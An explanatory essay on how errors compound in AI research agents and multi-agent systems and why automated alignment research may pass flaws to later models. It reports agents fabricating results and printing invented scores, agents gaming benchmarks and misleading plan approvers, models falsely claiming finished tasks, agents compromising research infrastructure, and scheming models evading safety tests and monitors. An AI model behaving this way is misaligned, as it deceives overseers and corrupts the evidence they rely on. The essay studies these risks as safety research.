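The audits follow errors only as far as the finished paper. None reports a case in which later work cited or built on an agent-written paper with a known flaw. But the audits weren't designed to find such cases, and most of the papers are recent, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. In one case the developers prevented it by withdrawing, under a prior agreement, a paper by The AI Scientist v2 that had scored well enough for acceptance at a 2025 workshop.

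Chen's rates imply that 16 of the 27 accepted Agents4Science papers checked contain at least one fabrication. A good place to start would be to list every work that cites those 16 and see whether it uses an affected number or method. For example, a later method could look worse than it is when compared with a false score.

Other agents could pick up the errors too. Trehan and Chopra's system got its ideas by combining published papers, and the AI Scientist favoured benchmarks with high previous scores. A high score from a fabricated result could influence which benchmark the next agent chooses, before that agent has run any experiments.

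## How errors grow across steps and between agents

Under the pⁿ formula, one wrong step ruins the whole project, so even a small error rate makes a long enough project almost certain to fail. Some people have therefore concluded that language models can never do long tasks reliably.

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. LeCun supposes that every token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only 0.005% of 10,000-token answers. LeCun still saw language models as essentially a dead end in April 2026, according to Brown University (2026).

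### Independence and recovery

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems, especially those guided by a verifier, meet its assumptions of independent errors, a constant error rate and no later repairs.

LeCun stated the first assumption himself, writing "assuming independence of errors" on his slides (quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as noted in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

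The formula can be far off when token errors are not independent. Suppose a model misreads one question in ten and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Then 10% of all tokens are wrong, and the formula predicts that 0.003% of 100-token answers will be correct. But 90% of the answers are correct, whatever their length.

A model's ability to correct its own errors matters even more. A reply in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

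Suppose that at each step a correct project goes wrong with probability e, and a flawed one gets repaired with probability r. In the long run, the share c of projects that are correct settles where the two flows balance:

e × c = r × (1 − c), so c = r/(e + r).

If e is 1% and r is 10%, about 91% of projects are correct at any late step. Without repairs, 37% would be correct after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. So even a modest repair rate keeps most projects correct, provided that something reveals the mistakes, such as a program failing. There may be no such sign when a claim is false but plausible.

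### What longer tasks do and don't refute

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

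This growth shows that language models aren't stuck with short tasks. It is still consistent with the formula, because e can fall. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would imply a risk of 18% per minute, and a horizon of 214 minutes would imply a risk of 0.3% per minute.

A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. Under the same assumptions, a model with a 214-minute horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three minutes or less. Comparing horizons at different success rates would test the formula. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32), and a clear departure from that ratio would be evidence against the formula. But longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so a mismatch could have more than one cause.

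Most of METR's tasks involve software, so an agent can run its code and find out that something is broken. An agent drawing conclusions from a literature search gets much less feedback like this.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They first turned the formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

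H = ln(s)/ln(p).

If a model independently has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. When accuracy is already high, a per-step gain that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

To study execution alone, the team supplied all the planning and knowledge the task required. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, and the plan was a list of those words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

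The team ran this test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result, so near-perfect accuracy on the first turn was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns.

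The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop came from new mistakes rather than inherited ones.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha's team rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models still did worse than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed almost perfect. But accuracy fell in the large models too as the team added errors to the history, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a text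 full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text in the same manner, or that they may be working out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

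Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps.

These results are from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than research. Self-conditioning also appeared in the team's more realistic agent tests. Reasoning is less certain to remove the effect in a long research project. A model can add up a list again from the beginning, but an agent can't repeat every earlier experiment before starting the next one, so it has to trust some of its own results.

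### Where deep research agents go wrong

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and combine what they find into an answer or report. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 runs from two agent systems, each tested with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 tasks. They divided each run into stretches of work with one immediate aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Language models flagged possible errors, and seven experts checked them, each spending over 300 hours on the work.

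A stretch counted as an error only if it introduced, used or settled on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the answer. Failed searches and guesses that the agent later dropped didn't count. By this standard, 67.7% of the runs contained an error.

Searching was common but caused few errors relative to its frequency. Error rates were much higher when an agent decided what to believe and when it wrote the final answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most frequent fault, but runs in which the agent missed checks or clung to an early candidate were more likely to fail. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent with incomplete evidence may write a synthesis that its sources barely support, a fault that fits the writing stage.

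Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% also contained an error, so a mistake along the way does not always ruin the final answer. But someone who reuses other parts of a report may still repeat a false claim that the agent used on the way to a correct conclusion.

Many of the harmful errors began as an early claim that later steps treated as fact. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about six agents, emphasising hallucinations that carried over from one step to the next. The agents' tasks were selected to expose hallucinations.

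### Several agents on one task

Developers often divide a task among several agents, partly hoping the agents will catch one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. The single agent and each group had the same total allowance for reasoning.

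| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
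| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some direct exchange between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the factors in the last column as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. The factor of 17.2 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers. That would be impossible, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of the tasks. It is also odd to apply this measure to independent agents, since they don't coordinate and the same study reports a coordination failure rate of zero for them.

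The study also defines a task-level factor, the group's error rate divided by the single agent's, and reports it as about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply a single-agent error rate of 53.4%, compared with 63.0% for independent agents (a factor of 1.18) and 53.7% for centralized ones (1.01). Working independently therefore raised the error rate somewhat, and an orchestrator roughly offset the increase.

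*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit for this kind of factor. If n agents each do a separate part of a task, each fails independently with probability p, and one failure spoils the result, the group fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than np. So the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and Kim's main comparison used no more than four. Yet the paper cites 17.2 and 4.4 beside this theorem, although they measure something else. Later readers could easily take them for failure rates.

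The trace-level factor by itself also didn't help to predict which groups would succeed once Kim's team had accounted for their other measures. The type of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, where agents can study different aspects of a company at the same time, centralized groups completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents completed 34.9%. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, centralized groups completed 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. Some groups assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, when one agent could do it all in three turns.

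Agents that read one another's work may also agree too easily. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It argues that this happens because better models write more persuasive reasons, which other agents then accept. If that holds generally, a stronger model could do its own tasks better but be less reliable at catching other agents' errors.

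### One outdated notice in six systems

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single error through six popular frameworks for cooperating agents. They gave the first agent standing instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice, excluding any that rejected it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even though some of these groups included a reviewer or quality tester. The error advanced one agent at a time when agents worked in a chain, but reached the whole group within about three steps when all of them could read one another's messages.

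Hearing the error from several colleagues makes an agent more likely to accept it. In Xie and colleagues' model of the process, each colleague who has adopted the error has the same chance β of passing it on in a round. With k such colleagues, the chance of adoption is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

In groups where all agents can read each other's messages, the best fit to the data gave a β of 37%, so three colleagues together would pass on the error with a probability of 75%. The chance that an agent dropped the error in a given round was only 2.5%. Yet the three colleagues' messages all come from one notice, so they provide no more evidence than one message would.

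How far an error spread also depended heavily on which agent made it first. In two frameworks where a manager coordinates the workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent. One that began with a worker reached 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Checking the manager's output therefore protects more of the group than checking one worker's.

The team also varied when a correction arrived. A correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. The later correction therefore left more work to review, but this doesn't show that it was less likely to succeed.

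The experiment shows how an error spreads once it is present, not how often agents introduce one. It may overstate the spread of ordinary mistakes, because models learn to follow their standing instructions and might be less likely to accept an odd claim from another agent.

### An archive that agents write and read

The closest experiment to a scientific literature written by agents used AgentRxiv, a shared archive where agents post reports and search for earlier ones. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) ran it with Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems that Luo's team later examined for hidden research faults. The agents, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, looked for better ways to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test.

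One system wrote 40 papers in sequence. Before each paper, it read five earlier reports from the archive and five human papers. The best score rose from 70.2%, with no special method, to 78.2%. When the system could not read earlier reports, the best score stalled at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. Three systems sharing the archive reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers in total and cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single system.

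Some of the improvement probably comes from picking the best of many scores. With 40 equally good methods, this could add about four points, or less because they were all tested on the same problems. But it can't easily explain the advantage of reading earlier reports, since the comparison without the archive could have benefited from it too.

The best method helped on other tests. With GPT-4o mini, it raised scores from 63.1% to 70.8% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical questions. On MATH-500, however, the average gain across five models was only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%.

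Some of the reports contained invented results. When code failed, a repair program sometimes deleted the central part of the method or added lines that printed realistic scores based on random numbers. In other cases the agent ran out of attempts and made up figures for the paper. Schmidgall and Moor suspect the selection of papers encouraged this, because an automatic grader seemed to favour reports with higher scores. They had to inspect the code and output by hand before publishing any accuracy figure.

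Those checks protect the published scores, but the agents may still have read unsound reports. Every paper became available as soon as an agent uploaded it, and the archive's search ranked papers by text similarity, not by whether their results were real. The study doesn't measure how many later papers used a false one.

Verified scores rose, so false reports didn't stop progress on this task. MATH-500 probably helped, since an agent that borrowed a useless method could test it on the benchmark and get a poor score. In a field without such a quick test, a useless method might stay in use. Researchers could measure this by planting a few reports with false results in the archive, then counting how many later papers adopt their methods and how many drop them after a test.

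### What checks between steps cost

A simple calculation shows why the timing of checks matters. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and a perfect check takes as much work as one step. When a check finds an error, the agent repeats all the steps since the last check that found none.

| When the agent checks | Expected steps of work | Expected checks | Total cost |
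|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 273 | 3 | 276 |
| After every 10 steps | 111 | 11 | 122 |
| After every step | 101 | 101 | 202 |

Checking only at the end wastes the work done after an error, and checking constantly uses more checks than necessary. Real checks also miss some errors. If a check after every ten steps misses half of the flawed blocks, about 60% of projects end up correct, compared with 37% without checks.

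In Kim's experiments, groups whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent groups made 4.6% more. An orchestrator was especially good at restoring information that an agent had left out. But centralized groups took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and completed no more tasks on average, so checking was worth the extra turns mainly where the work could be divided.

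Another approach is to check individual claims before later steps rely on them. Wang and colleagues built a program called DRIFT that lists the claims in a run, looks for evidence for each one and traces which later steps depend on it. DRIFT improved error detection by up to 30 percentage points over other ways of using a model to inspect the log. It works on finished runs, so it finds errors but doesn't prevent them. It also takes its evidence from the run itself, so a false web page the agent read could count as support.

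Xie's team built a checking layer that works while the agents are still communicating. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends back any that contradict the record and can look up those that are new. In its strictest setting, it looks up every uncertain claim. Another setting saves resources by looking up only uncertain claims from influential agents, such as a manager. The team reports that the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. But if a false claim enters the record as confirmed, the layer will let through messages that repeat it and send back messages that correct it.

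## Automated alignment research built on unchecked results

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. When AI systems do this research, developers can use the results to train the next system and test its safety, and that system may then do more of the research. A mistake could therefore make the next system worse at reviewing later research, whereas a false claim in a medical journal does not make later reviewers less able to catch it.

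*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how such a programme might run. Agents of generation N and human researchers study how to make generation N+1 safe, then estimate the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess generation N+2. People hand over more of the work each time.

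Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Their argument depends on four conditions: AI-produced results shape the next system; people cannot check them all in depth; related models share the errors that get through, so the errors don't cancel out; and later work inherits those errors before anyone corrects them.

### How much of the research AI does

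Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area had reached the top level, where no person is involved. Anthropic's own models made the ratings based on Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure depends on AI judgements of how much AI did.

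OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

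On 5 November, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic after spending 11 weeks on the company's internal data. The group found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with high uncertainty. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

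None of these figures measures alignment research on its own, and most of the work they cover probably makes models more capable. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that when work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

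People still make the main decisions. At OpenAI they set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

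AI-produced code and experiments already shape new models, but there is much less evidence that AI-produced conclusions about safety do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that existing data may not show whether safety research and human oversight are keeping pace, and propose ways to track this.

### Whether people can check the results

Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000. This ratio gives an idea of how thinly human attention has to be spread, but it isn't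 the share of research results that people read, because the system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than faulty reasoning.

Bowkis and colleagues think more reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and people's judgement about them is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small, harmless model apply to a larger one. If a developer trains agents on human approval of such work, the errors that survive will be the ones people tend to overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

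The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the work. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some of it tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on tests. Some resembles ordinary science, where researchers test a hypothesis against data. The rest is conceptual, such as developing an overall safety strategy, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it.

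Carlsmith thinks automating the first two kinds is promising. Scientists have a good record of evaluating experiments, and alignment researchers have unusual advantages because they can look inside the models they study and run experiments at computer speed. Automated experiments could then improve the methods for checking conceptual work, which he thinks humans have a much weaker record of evaluating. He accepts that even a safety case built on experiments needs some conceptual judgement to combine the evidence.

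Another reply is that checking work can be easier than producing it. A reader can verify a proof she could never have found, and if people could solve alignment without AI help, they must be able to recognise a good solution. Carlsmith raises this point himself, but adds that people who review a colleague's work usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. He compares this to a detective who believes Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob could hardly have made up so much detail. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were capable of that.

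The reply also works better for claims that something happens than for claims that it never does. No number of honest answers can show that a model will never deceive people, although one transcript can show that it does. If a model deceives nobody in 3,000 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 cases per million conversations. That limit holds only for conversations like the ones in the test.

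### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested how far agents can get when outcomes are measurable. Its first study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), came out in April and asked whether language models could help to align themselves. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the idea to ten common failures. (The lead author is not the Chen of the fabrication audit.)

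| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request worded to get round safety training |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure |
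| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know |

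For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model, usually with 2 to 4 billion weights and at most 7 billion. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and shared it with all five agents. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use the benchmarks' own questions.

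Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the team calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

The team combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. The team also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

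Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The team used this benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so it provides weaker evidence than Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods also improved Petri results for almost every failure, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

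For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But this compares the average of the best results from several automated runs with the average of six human proposals. Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

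Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing their scores and the people could not. The team also reported the best of roughly 150 attempts, which also inflates the score. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had more time and stronger incentives. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

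A fairer comparison would give people as many attempts as the agents, but that would be expensive. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

### What the tests would miss

The agents can improve only what people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. They did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, and an accepted method may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. The version on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the paper's restriction to "well-characterized" failures.

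The study's own results suggest that a good score can mislead. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In another experiment, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently new, and these did as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks, or better. The Petri audits found differences that the benchmark scores did not show. The new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

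Some agents also tried to cheat, which an AI monitor confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent ran the same model again, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

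The last experiment came closest to the loop that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a somewhat more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65% of the gap on Petri with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, closed 72% of the gap.

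Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The team rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which rules out one way of gaming the audit. But a model could still learn to behave well in the kinds of scenario Petri generates and behave worse elsewhere. A second audit that Sonnet 5 had not optimised for would better show how much of the 65% reflects a general change.

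### Why errors may not cancel out

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced studies to err in the same direction more often than human ones, because related agents share weights, training data and training methods. Combining the studies can then give false confidence even if each one is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that a new agent is scheming and gives it ten tests. A safe agent always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes should lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02%.

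Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption about how agents behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes every test. After ten passes, the correct probability that the agent is scheming is about 2.5%, which is 100 times the earlier figure. More tests that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below 2.4%.

Anthropic's study had some of this overlap. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three. The agents also tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique with support in published research. A hidden flaw in that technique would affect nearly every method on the leaderboard, although the agreement itself isn't an error.

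Human researchers also make correlated mistakes, because they share teachers, methods and fashions. Whether AI makes this worse depends partly on how a developer arranges the work. Some benchmarks in Anthropic's study score answers by a fixed rule instead of using a language model, which might have the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the answers. A developer can also have a model from another company review the work, though the two models may have learnt some of the same mistakes. Neither precaution would help if the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

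### Whether later work inherits the errors

A faulty measure of success could spread an error especially far. At present, people usually define the measures and agents try to score well on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to define measures too, and any flaw in one would affect all the research that optimises for it. Errors could also spread through training, since experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can pick up traits from generated data that looks harmless.

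In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. The same could happen in alignment research, because if a method fails on the next model, researchers have a reason to look for the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

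They answer that this process may be too slow. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith similarly argues that when a mistake spoils capabilities research, the training run fails and the developer tries again, but the developer might not get a second attempt after a mistake in a safety case.

How convincing this is depends on how dangerous the next system is and how visible its failures are. So far, some serious failures have been discovered in time for developers to respond. After finding in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system, tightened its controls and paused some training. This is evidence that developers can correct visible failures, but it provides little evidence about errors that make a system look safe, which are the ones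 the argument is about.

No published case appears to show an undetected error passing from one generation's alignment research into the next and growing there. For now, the case for this risk rests on argument. Some parts of the argument are supported by evidence, but that evidence comes from mistakes by single models that somebody caught. Agents have fabricated results in papers, for example, and Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

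Undetected errors can't appear in the record, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence against the argument, and waiting is unlikely to refute it. Experiments with planted errors would be more informative. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could extend this by letting agents use the collection to train and assess a small model, then having that model help with the next round. Because they would know where the errors were, they could count how many survived each round and check whether the safety estimates drifted from the truth.
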